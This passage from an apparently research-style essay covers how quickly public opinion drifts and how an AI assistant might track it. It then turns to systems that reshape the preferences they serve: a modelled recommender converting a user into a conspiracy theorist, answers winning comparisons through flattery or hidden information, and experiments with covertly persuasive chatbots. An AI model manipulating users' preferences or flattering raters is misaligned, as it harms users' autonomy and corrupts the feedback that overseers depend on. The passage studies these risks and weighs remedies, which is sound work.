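*Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) measured the yearly change in 483 attitudes from the General Social Survey and 187 from the American National Election Studies, which interview citizens of voting age. Each attitude had at least three readings over at least ten years, and its yearly rate of change is the slope of a straight line fitted to those readings.

| | General Social Survey, 1972–2016 | Election studies, 1952–2012 |
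| --- | --- | --- |
| Median change per year | 0.24 points | 0.27 points |
| Mean change per year | 0.34 points | 0.43 points |
| Mean change from first reading to last | 8.3 points | 12.2 points |
| Average time covered | 25 years | 32.5 years |

The election studies show faster change partly because their wording is less consistent. For example, one question asked about support for "the women's liberation movement" until 1984 and for "the women's movement" from 1986.

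Support for same-sex marriage shows the largest change in the General Social Survey data. In 1988, 11.6% of Americans agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry. By 2016, 59.2% did, a rise of about 1.7 points a year. Support grew by about 1.4 points a year until 2008, when it reached 39%, and by 2.5 points a year afterwards. Only 5% of the attitudes in the survey moved faster than 0.97 points a year. Abortion is closer to the usual pattern. In 1972, 48.9% thought that a poor woman who could not afford more children should have access to a legal abortion, and in 2016, 43.9% did.

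These results update a 1992 finding by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro that average opinion stayed mostly stable on more than 1,000 questions that American pollsters repeated between 1935 and 1990.

Some published averages are higher because they exclude opinions that did not change. In *Is There Real Opinion Change?*, Smith examined 137 attitudes from the General Social Survey over an average of 15 years. About a third showed no significant change. Those with a steady trend moved an average of 1.1 points a year, and only 6% of them moved faster than 2.5 points a year. Smith's average is the better guide for a developer who already knows which opinions are changing, but one who has to track every question should find Rosenfeld's averages more useful.

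### How a population changes when its members don't

Average opinion can shift without anybody changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views come of age. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, a cohort being a group of people born around the same time. Suppose adulthood lasts 60 years, so about one adult in 60 dies each year and one young person comes of age to replace them. If 20% of those who die supported a policy and 70% of those who come of age do, support rises by 50/60, or about 0.8 percentage points a year.

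Replacement could raise support by at most 1.7 points a year, even if everyone who died opposed the policy and everyone who came of age supported it. Support for same-sex marriage rose at about that rate for 28 years, and no generation was ever that united, so many adults must have changed their minds. The share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993, several times faster than replacement could achieve. Rosenfeld found that opinion turned in every birth cohort at about that time, and suggests this was because of Bill Clinton's promises on gay rights in the 1992 campaign and the growing number of gay people who came out to friends and relatives. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes*, also found that individual change contributed more than population turnover to the change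 in attitudes on same-sex relationships between 2002 and 2018.

On most subjects, public opinion changes more because younger generations replace older ones than because people change their minds. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, compared these two sources of change for 283 attitudes, behaviors and identities in the General Social Survey. The method measures how much a person's birth cohort helps predict their answer after accounting for survey year, and vice versa. Cohort helped more for 195 items (69%), and the two helped equally for same-sex marriage. Abortion ranked 237th for total change.

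Change within a cohort can come from growing older or from events that affect everyone. A survey of different people each year cannot fully separate the two, because a person's age is the survey year minus the year of birth.

Replacement and changes of mind can also move opinion in opposite directions. James Davis, who founded the General Social Survey, called replacement the social climate and change within cohorts the weather. In 1980, he concluded that replacement was slowly making Americans more liberal, while conservative shifts within cohorts offset some of the change. A stable average could therefore be the result of two opposing shifts, and it would start to move if either one stopped.

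Opinions on sensitive subjects seem to change more through cohort replacement. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, studied 56 questions from the World Values Survey in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They fitted one model in which each cohort's average stays fixed and another in which it can rise or fall in a straight line. If the second model explains little more than the first, replacement accounts for most of the change. This was more often the case for questions that people find hard to discuss. They suggest that such beliefs may be central to how people see the world, and that people who rarely discuss a subject have fewer occasions to reconsider it. The surveys interviewed different people each time, so a cohort's average could stay the same even if individuals changed their minds in opposite directions.

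Opinion change is easiest to forecast when it comes from younger generations replacing older ones, since most of the adults of 2036 are already adults. A developer could ask people of different ages what they think now and calculate how the average will move as the oldest die, which would remove much of the lag. But this method would have failed for same-sex marriage, a sensitive subject on which adults did change their minds. It would also have missed much of the rise in belief in climate change reported in *Ten-year panel data confirm generation gap but climate beliefs increase*, which followed people from 2009 to 2018 and found that belief rose at similar rates across ages.

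An assistant's users can turn over much faster than a country's adults. If a quarter of users are replaced each year, and support for some policy is 20 points higher among the new users than among those who left, average support rises by 5 points a year. That is three times as fast as support for same-sex marriage rose among the public.

### Jumps and reversals

A slope fitted over decades can hide much faster change within a few years. Between 1964 and 1972, the share of Americans who thought the country should have stayed out of Vietnam rose from 22.5% to 56.9%, or 4.3 points a year. Rosenfeld chose questions with a long history partly to exclude subjects like this one, which changed while people were forming opinions about it. The typical rates are therefore too low for current events, which people often ask assistants about.

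The slopes also understate movement that reverses. The share of Americans who named civil rights or racial problems as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 50% during 1963, then fell below 20% by 1965. It moved at least 75 points in total but ended less than 15 points from where it began. Abortion attitudes have also moved back and forth, although the net change between 1972 and 2016 was small. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* describes a conservative shift in the 1980s, a more liberal period in the 1990s, a sharp conservative turn in the early 2000s and a liberal drift since then. Differences between generations were minimal, so generational replacement explains little of this movement.

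Smith looked for the largest jumps in the General Social Survey up to 1991 and found 36 among about 2,600 intervals of one or two years. Fourteen came mainly from events. Confidence in the military rose by 27 points between early 1990 and early 1991, when the United States and its allies won the Gulf War. Support for military spending rose after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Iran hostage crisis, but was back at its 1978 level by 1982. Ten other jumps came from changes in the survey itself, usually in the order of the questions, so an assistant that followed them would have been adapting to changes in the questionnaire.

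Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, again 1.7 points a year, then fell to 65% in May 2026. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from 2022 would have predicted 78% for 2026, which is 13 points too high. A forecast of no change since 2022 would have been 6 points too high. Most of the fall is among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% to 37% in four years, or 4.5 points a year. Democrats' support stayed at 87%.

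Since 2023, public attitudes to AI have held steady on one measure but shifted on another. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. It rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has since been 51%, 50% and 52%. Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the surveys, gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the latest one, so the small rise between 2025 and 2026 could easily be chance. Gallup (2026) asked whether AI does more harm than good, and the share who thought so fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. A developer who followed only the first question would conclude that opinion had settled and would miss the 8-point rise in the second over the last year.

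### How many answers a system would need

The earlier formula for the fastest tolerable drift was v ≈ 0.77·ε³/σ², where ε is the permitted root-mean-square error. For a yes-or-no question, the target is the share of the public that would answer yes. If each answer comes from a randomly chosen person, the variance σ² is again 0.25 when the public is evenly split, and lower when opinion is lopsided. Most of this variation is disagreement between people, but it affects the estimate in the same way as inconsistency in one person's answers.

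For a permitted error of 5 points and the long-run rise in support for same-sex marriage:

tolerable drift = 0.77 × 0.05³ / 0.25 ≈ 0.000385 per answer

answers needed = 0.017 / 0.000385 ≈ 44 a year

Fewer than one random answer a week would therefore have been enough for a system to follow the largest change of opinion in the General Social Survey. At that rate, the best step size is about 0.013, so the system's memory covers about 75 answers, or 20 months. Its setting would lag the public by about 3 points and have a random error of about 4 points, for a combined error of about 5. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the cube of the combined error, so reducing that error to 1 point takes 125 times as many answers, or about 5,500 a year.

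| Opinion | Points a year | A frozen system is 5 points behind after | Answers a year for a 5-point error | Answers a year for a 1-point error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| median attitude, General Social Survey | 0.24 | 21 years | 6 | 780 |
| faster than 95% of those attitudes | 0.97 | 5 years | 25 | 3,100 |
| same-sex marriage, 1988–2016 | 1.7 | 3 years | 44 | 5,500 |
| Vietnam War, 1964–72 | 4.3 | 14 months | 112 | 14,000 |
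| same-sex marriage among Republicans, 2022–26 | 4.5 | 13 months | 117 | 14,600 |

Existing surveys come close to these numbers. The most frequently asked questions in Hout's data had about 64,000 answers over 46 years, or 1,400 a year. By the formula, that is enough to track a change of 1.7 points a year with an error of about 1.6 points. A frozen system would also do well on the median question. It would take two decades to fall 5 points behind public opinion, far longer than any company has kept a chatbot in service.

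The formula assumes steady drift, so its results are less reassuring when opinion jumps. When concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, a system with 44 answers a year and a step size of 0.013 would have needed about 21 months to get back within 5 points of actual opinion. With 5,500 answers a year and a suitably smaller step size, it would have needed about four months. A system that also tested for sudden changes could recover sooner.

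### A thousand questions and small groups

An assistant has to follow far more than one opinion. Its users ask about abortion, drugs, religion, parenting and war, and the public may want a different answer in each case. Suppose there are 1,000 separate yes-or-no questions, all moving at 1.7 points a year. Suppose also that the developer may want to follow a group that makes up only 1% of the people who answer:

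| What the system follows | Answers a year for a 5-point error | Answers a year for a 1-point error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one question, whole public | 44 | 5,500 |
| 1,000 questions, whole public | 44,000 | 5.5 million |
| one question, the 1% group | 4,400 | 550,000 |
| 1,000 questions, the 1% group | 4.4 million | 550 million |

Opinion on most questions moves more slowly than this. At the average rate of 0.34 points a year, a fifth as many answers would be enough, or about nine per question each year. But the developer doesn't know in advance which opinion will move quickly next. With nine answers a year and a step size to match, the system's estimate for a question that moved like same-sex marriage would eventually be about 14 points out of date.

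Collecting 44,000 answers a year doesn't require 44,000 people. In principle, 44 new people a year could each answer all 1,000 questions, but the errors would then be related. If those 44 people happened to be unusually religious, the system would be wrong in the same direction on hundreds of questions. Even with independent errors, a typical error of 5 points would leave about 40 of the 1,000 questions wrong by more than 10 points at any given time.

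Links between opinions can make it easier for a system to keep up. In 2006, only 13% of Americans who thought gay sex "always wrong" supported same-sex marriage, compared with 84% of those who thought it "not wrong at all". A system given one answer can make a good guess at the other. But related opinions don't always move together. Support for gay rights rose quickly while support for abortion rights stayed level or fell slightly, though both are liberal positions. Rosenfeld notes that support for old-fashioned racism kept declining after the 1960s while white opposition to affirmative action increased. If a reward model had learned in 1990 that these opinions go together, and then updated all of them from the fastest-moving one, it would have been wrong about the others.

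Opinion in groups within a population can move much faster than the average. Support for same-sex marriage fell 6 points nationally, but it fell 18 points among Republicans and did not change among Democrats. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a similar split: between 2023 and 2026, the share who worried about this rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. An assistant that tracked the national average perfectly and applied it to everyone would still have become less accurate for both groups.

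A developer can avoid most of the extra surveying needed to follow a small group by recruiting its members directly. She is then back to needing 44 answers per question, provided she knows which groups to look for. In 2023, liberals and conservatives gave nearly the same answers to this question, so nobody needed to study them separately.

### When the answers come from the wrong people

The figure of 44 assumes that people are chosen at random, but users choose whether to rate a chatbot's replies. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives an example from ordinary polling. In an online poll that anyone could join, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, the figure was 3%.

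A bias of 17 points equals ten years of change at the speed opinion moved on same-sex marriage, or about 70 years at the median speed. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not correct the bias.

A constant bias might be tolerable for measuring change, since it cancels when a developer subtracts last year's figure from this year's. But the bias changes whenever the mix of people who give feedback changes. If the product becomes popular with a new group, or the company moves the rating buttons, the figures can shift while public opinion stays the same. So I would trust a few thousand random interviews a year over many millions of clicks, at least on questions the public's view is supposed to decide. The interviews could also serve as a check on the clicks by showing how far the two differ and whether the gap is growing.

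Random samples also lose some precision in practice. Pew's survey of 3,488 people has a margin of error of 1.8 points, slightly wider than a perfectly random sample of that size would give. By my calculation, it is about as precise as a perfectly random sample of 3,000 people, so the loss is modest.

### When the question changes

Answers from different years are comparable only if the question means the same thing each time. Roser notes that Pew's 2021 survey asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples such as recognizing speech or pictures. Later surveys asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)", and Pew reports the results as one trend. The technology has also changed a great deal since 2021, so someone who was relaxed about speech recognition then and worries about autonomous agents now may have had the same values throughout. An assistant should still change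 what it says about AI to this person, but a developer would be wrong to infer that their views on other subjects have changed.

The answer options offered also affect the results. In the spring of 2026, 39% of Americans in Gallup's survey said that AI does more harm than good, while 52% chose equal amounts of both. In a Quinnipiac survey from the same spring that Roser cites, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. The 16-point difference in the "more harm" answers is as large as nine years of change in opinion on same-sex marriage. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later found 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival, a higher share than YouGov found among either liberals or conservatives in the same year. Roser concludes that wording matters but does not change the overall picture, since every survey found more negative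 views than positive ones. The surveys are therefore good enough to show which side is larger, but not to guide a system that has to hit a target within 5 points, because no single wording is the correct one for defining that target.

The order of questions can change people's answers. In the General Social Survey, confidence in the people running education changed by about 18 points between 1974 and 1975, which Smith attributes to the question's context. Conversations with a chatbot vary far more than questionnaires do, so the same request for feedback may follow a joke in one conversation and a refusal in another.

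### Questions nobody has asked

A system can only follow opinions that somebody measures. The General Social Survey first asked about same-sex marriage in 1988, and the election studies did not ask until 2008. Rosenfeld complains that the big surveys also started too late to record how many Americans had gay friends or relatives, one likely cause of the change in opinion. Gallup first asked about the morality of changing one's gender in 2021. In each case, people had opinions, or were forming them, before the surveys measured them.

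This problem is worse for an assistant, because its users constantly bring situations that no survey covers. No one has decades of data on how frank a chatbot should be with a grieving teenager, or when an agent should interrupt its user to ask for permission. The developer has to guess from opinions about similar cases. A 10-point error in that guess equals six years of change at the fastest long-run rate in the General Social Survey, and tracking the existing survey questions more closely won't correct it.

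## What happens when the system changes the preferences it follows?

A system can achieve low regret by changing what people want. Suppose that, without any influence from an assistant, the public would move from 0.3 to 0.5 on the frankness dial over 100 rounds. One assistant has no influence on its users and follows them with a step size of 0.05. Its lag grows to about 0.04, and without noise its dynamic regret is 0.11. Another assistant stays at 0.3 and persuades people to keep wanting 0.3, so its dynamic regret is zero.

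The persuasive assistant scores perfectly on the usual measures. Its users also seem unusually easy to serve, because their path length is zero too. But its total loss is 1.35 when measured against where opinion would have gone without persuasion, about twelve times the loss of the assistant that followed opinion. Asking the users wouldn't reveal the problem, because they really are satisfied.

### A model of preferences that the system can change

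Researchers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The aim is the largest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of cognitive states of the person, θ
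- a set of actions, a
- a transition rule, which gives the chance of each next pair of s and θ, given the current pair and the action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Under the transition rule, the system's action affects the person's next cognitive state, θ. The same action can have different rewards under different cognitive states, so the model alone doesn't determine what the system should maximize.

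In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original state. His rewards are:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob in his original state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's reward in each round, judged by his preferences at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories for H rounds gives a reward of −100 in the first round and 100 in each round after that, for a total of 100·(H − 2). Doing nothing gives 10·H. Over two rounds, doing nothing gives the higher total, 20 compared with 0. Converting Bob gives the higher total over three rounds, 100 compared with 30, and over ten rounds, 800 compared with 100.

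Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible reward functions, where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without the change, the best policy over a long enough period always causes it.

### What current training methods reward

Many recommender systems learn to maximize clicks over time. A click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so these systems add up rewards in the way that favors converting Bob.

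Raters compare a chatbot's answers after reading them, which Carroll and colleagues liken to judging everything by the preferences the person ends up with. Under that standard, influencing the person becomes the higher-scoring choice even sooner. With a single round, the converted Bob rates the action that converted him at 100, while the original Bob rates doing nothing at only 10. In the same way, an answer can win a comparison by flattering the rater or hiding information.

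A system that optimizes a fixed reward model serves the person's initial preferences. This protects Bob if the developer collected the data before he became a conspiracy theorist. If she collected it afterwards, the system would keep him a conspiracy theorist and would convert him again if he ever recovered. Retraining might not help, since the converted Bob would ask for the same thing again.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also push them toward different ones. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he won't pursue poetry unless his assistant encourages him. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him, and he then comes to dislike the life. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his life is going well by his original standards.

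These comparisons with real training methods depend on simplifying assumptions. The examples prove that each way of judging a system can go wrong, but they don't show how often real systems go wrong.

### Eight objectives and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| real-time reward | the person at each moment | converted | often rewards influence |
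| final reward | the person at the end | converted | ignores all earlier objections |
| initial reward | the person at the start | left alone | can lock in old preferences |
| natural shifts reward | the person as they would have become without the system | left alone | would still push Derek into poetry |
| constrained real-time reward | the person at each moment, but only if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | left alone | often allows only inaction |
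| myopic reward | the person now, ignoring later rounds | left alone | allows influence that pays at once |
| privileged reward | one version of the person, picked by the designer | depends on the pick | somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | every version the person could become | left alone | often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. It accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then picks an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy can improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. This allows some influence, such as teaching a skill that the person would value both before and after learning it. But the original Bob objects to any conspiracy theories, so the only acceptable policy in his case is to do nothing.

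Another example shows why no formula is likely to settle which preference changes are acceptable. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents while tired and welcomes once energized. Carroll and colleagues give her the same rewards as Bob, with nudging in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob, yet an objective that uses only these rewards has to treat them alike. Telling the cases apart requires a standard for good and bad change, which has to come from outside the model.

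### When people adapt to what they get

A system can influence people's preferences without planning to. For example, people may get used to a blunt assistant and come to want more bluntness. *Performative prediction* is the study of learning from data that depend on what the learner does. Cutler and colleagues combine it with drift.

On the dial, suppose that users of an assistant with setting x come to want

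θ = b + a·x

Here b is what users would want from an assistant set to 0, and a is how strongly the setting affects what they want. Let b = 0.2 and a = 0.5. Users of an assistant at 0 want 0.2, so the developer retrains it to 0.2. They then want 0.3, and once it is retrained to 0.3, they want 0.35. The setting approaches an equilibrium at b/(1 − a) = 0.4, where users want exactly what they get.

Cutler and colleagues give a condition under which exactly one equilibrium exists. Let γ be the most that people's reaction can change the slope of the loss per unit of change in the setting. With μ again the minimum curvature of the loss, the condition is

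γ < μ

Each full retraining then reduces the distance to the equilibrium to at most γ/μ times what it was before. On the dial, this factor is a. If a is 1 or more and b is positive, users move at least as far as the assistant does, so each adjustment makes another one necessary. The assistant would keep getting blunter until it reached the end of the dial.

When the equilibrium drifts, the earlier three-term tracking bound still holds, with μ replaced by μ − γ and the target's movement replaced by the equilibrium's. Suppose b rises by 0.001 per round, the typical answer error is 0.1 and a is again 0.5. With the best step size, the assistant is typically about 0.048 from the equilibrium, twice its tracking error when users don't react. But users' preferences move half as far as the assistant, so it misses what they currently want by only about 0.024, the same as when they don't react. Feedback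 therefore wouldn't show that the assistant was further from the equilibrium.

The equilibrium need not be the best outcome. Suppose users disagree more when the assistant is blunter, so that the variance in what they want is 0.05·x. At the equilibrium of 0.4, the average loss is 0.02, all of it from disagreement. At 0.3, users want 0.35 on average, which adds a loss of 0.0025, but the loss from disagreement falls to 0.015, for a lower total of 0.0175. Users of an assistant at 0.3 would still ask for 0.35 on average, and their feedback would move it back toward 0.4. To find the better setting, the developer would have to learn how the assistant's setting changes what users want, for instance by giving different groups different settings for long enough to see them adapt.

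### How far can chatbots move opinions?

No experiment has measured *a* for a commercial chatbot, but several have measured how far a chatbot can sway people when instructed to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations. In the studies of attitudes, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

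AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did, while elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance, moved them about 8 points further. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

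Among the 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the 12.9-point effect had faded at that rate every month, almost none of it would have remained after ten months. The studies used different models and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change was temporary and a little drift lasted.

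These participants had agreed to a paid conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

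| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations in the hidden-persuasion group, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity can't explain the whole difference. A brief remark in a conversation about something else is also much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Even for people who received a persuasive message because they were in that group, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

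Timing may also explain part of it. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the other group had last seen an argument weeks before. Among participants who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison is not causal, because participants' behavior determined who was included.

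A shift of one point would matter in a close election, and is about as much as American attitudes move in four years at the median rate. But the margin of error on the estimated shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. Users in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

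The experiment is good evidence that a hidden instruction about one policy doesn't easily change many minds. It is weaker evidence about the influence preference training might have, because a company could train a model to be more persuasive rather than just instruct it, and a general tendency such as flattery could appear in nearly every conversation. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favored it. This shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Once people are discussing a subject at length, a chatbot can change their attitudes without arguing openly.

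### When models and opinions feed each other

Chatbots learn from what people write, and people learn from chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that this feedback loop could entrench confident false beliefs across a whole population. In the paper's mathematical model, this has two causes, the loop itself and too much trust in what the system reports.

As a simplified example, suppose people estimate some quantity with a typical error of 0.1, and a chatbot reports their average estimate back to them. If they treat the report as independent evidence, as reliable as everything they already know, they will think their error has fallen to 0.07. After ten such rounds they will think it is 0.003, although nobody has learned anything new.

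The loop can also make people more alike. If each exchange moves every user a tenth of the way toward the average preference, the differences between users shrink by 88% after 20 exchanges. The squared loss falls as users become more alike, so the system is rewarded for this change. In the earlier example, where 60% of users want 0.2 and 40% want 0.8, the best setting of 0.44 has an average loss of 0.086, which would fall to about 0.001 after 20 exchanges. The average preference would still be 0.44, so a developer who tracked only that average would see no change.

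The paper tests the hypothesis with simulations and with WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. In the simulations, the loop reduced the diversity of knowledge and values. In WildChat, the variety of concepts fell when companies released new versions of the models. The paper describes this as partial support for the hypothesis.

The fall could have other explanations. A new version of the model can attract different users or make one kind of task more popular. If it were much better at programming, for example, conversations might become less varied without anyone changing their mind. A narrower range of topics also doesn't show that people have become confident in a false belief. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would need to randomly assign some participants not to use the model and track every participant's beliefs over time.

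Evidence from other technologies makes a loss of variety plausible. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which recommender systems made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied, and a study in which generative AI improved individual creative works but made them less diverse as a group.

### Limiting the influence

One remedy is to penalize a system for moving people's preferences away from a baseline, the course they would have taken without the system. In the opening example, suppose the developer adds to each assistant's loss a tenth of the squared distance between what users want and what they would have wanted. The loss is then 0.135 for the persuasive assistant and 0.11 for the one that follows users' preferences, so the better assistant has the lower loss.

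The penalty depends on a correct baseline. If the developer wrongly believes that opinion would have stayed at 0.3 anyway, she penalizes the assistant that followed a genuine change. Its score rises to 0.25, while the persuasive assistant's falls back to zero. A penalty with the wrong baseline therefore rewards keeping people's preferences from changing. Even with a correct baseline, the penalty can discourage good influence, since a tutor or a therapist is supposed to change how people think.

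Another remedy is to train the system to look only a short way ahead. This works in Bob's case, because converting him benefits the system only after the second round. It also prevents influence that takes many steps to carry out. But Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as a counterexample. Clickbait increases engagement now and erodes trust later, so a system that ignores later effects will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. A short horizon also makes a system less useful for anything that requires planning, such as teaching a course.

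Kanwal and Tran start from the view that systems which structure people's choices will always influence them. They propose that designers state openly how much influence they allow, and of what kind. A system would then maximize an estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

- it should not increase conflict between a person's immediate wants and their longer-term goals and values
- the person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it
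- it should not move their preferences too far or too fast from a baseline
- it should not make their factual beliefs less accurate
- when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open

The third limit applies to the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, added up over time. With the persuasive assistant, this distance grows by 0.002 each round, so the total is 10.1 after 100 rounds. If the limit were 5, the assistant would have to stop after 70 rounds.

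Kanwal and Tran criticize ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing, and a budget leaves more room to act. But comparing expected preferences can miss large changes. If a system were equally likely to push a person's preference up or down by 0.2, the expected change would be zero and the system would use none of its budget. Requiring people to endorse the outcome has the same weakness as final reward, because the system may have shaped the preferences they use to judge it. The other limits might catch some of these cases, such as persuasion that relies on false claims. The proposal is a framework without experiments, and it leaves the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline for others to decide.

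Outside auditors could also check what a system does instead of measuring what people would have wanted. Velez and colleagues note that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so an auditor could regularly send it the same prompts and look for new political content. This should work well against a secret instruction, but less well against gradual habituation, where the influence comes from replies that look ordinary.

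### Why the baseline is hard to measure

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a system, so estimating a baseline requires a control group. The control group in the basic income experiment also used a chatbot, but without the hidden instruction. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the instruction, not any influence the ordinary chatbot had on both groups.

To measure the influence of the chatbot itself, researchers would have to keep some people away from it. Kanwal and Tran cite such an experiment from before the 2018 American elections, in which losing access to Facebook made people less politically polarized and led them to read less news. But giving up a familiar service is different from never having had it, and people without access still talk to friends who use it. If a system changes a whole society's opinions, the control group's opinions will change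 too, and the comparison will underestimate the system's influence.

Detecting small effects also requires very large experiments. In the basic income study, the estimated shift in support for the payment had a standard error of 1.36 points with 2,566 respondents. A developer using the same design would need about 330,000 people to detect, at two standard errors, an induced change of 0.24 points, the median yearly movement of American attitudes. She would also have to repeat the experiment for every opinion she wanted to protect.

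Researchers also have to decide what would happen without the system. Carroll and colleagues assume that a system can always do nothing, but acknowledge that doing nothing can be hard to define in practice. A news feed, for example, has to show its items in some order. A student without an AI tutor might have a human tutor, a search engine or no help at all, and each would lead to different preferences. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline in education, and accept that the choice depends on culture and context. They also concede that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when people's preferences were already developing under addiction or discrimination.

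For some preferences there may be no baseline. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have no view on how frank it should be. She would form a preference only as she used it, and that preference would depend partly on how frank the developer had made it when she began.

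## Which of a person's successive preferences should the system follow?

Dynamic regret can't settle this question, because somebody has to answer it before anyone can calculate the regret. Suppose a woman wants her assistant at 0.3 on the frankness dial for 50 rounds and at 0.7 for the next 50. One assistant stays at 0.3 throughout, and another matches her exactly. Which of them has the lower loss depends on the comparator the developer chooses:

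| What counts as right | Loss if fixed at 0.3 | Loss if it matches her exactly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| what she wants in each round | 8 | 0 |
| what she wanted at the start | 0 | 8 |
| the average of the two, 0.5, throughout | 4 | 4 |

The mathematics works equally well for every row. A developer could even eliminate the tracking problem by choosing what the woman wanted at the start, since that target never changes. Philosophers have defended several comparators, mostly when discussing patients, promises and career choices rather than AI.

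### Learning more or wanting something else

The choice is easier when a person has only learned something, because her underlying goal may have stayed the same while her requests changed. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) describes someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a vintage steam train at ninety. At both ages he may want whatever gives him the most physical pleasure, and only his body has changed. Similarly, if the woman with the assistant is like the novelist who wanted a better draft all along, the right setting was 0.7 from the start, and the assistant that matched her requests lost 8 in the first half by doing so.

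Pettigrew doubts that every change in preferences can be explained by something the person wants throughout. For example, someone without children might value time with friends and volunteer work more than raising a child, but expect to prefer raising the child after adopting one. It is hard to name a lasting desire that would explain both preferences. Neither set of values is better informed, so more information won't show which one to follow.

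A developer could try to distinguish the two kinds of change by giving people the relevant information early. The novelist might ask for blunt comments as soon as she saw how they improved another writer's draft, while someone else could read many books on parenthood and still not want children. The test is imperfect because people can learn some things only by living through them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a related method, in which a language model helps users reflect on their values before the system learns from them. It cites consumer research in which people stated more stable preferences after considering trade-offs. However, questions that help people reflect can also influence what they prefer.

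Another suggestion is to follow the preferences the person would prefer to have. Pettigrew replies that these higher-order preferences often change along with the preferences they are about. The parent would rather be someone who values parenthood, and the childless person would not, so the developer again has to choose between them.

### Present preferences

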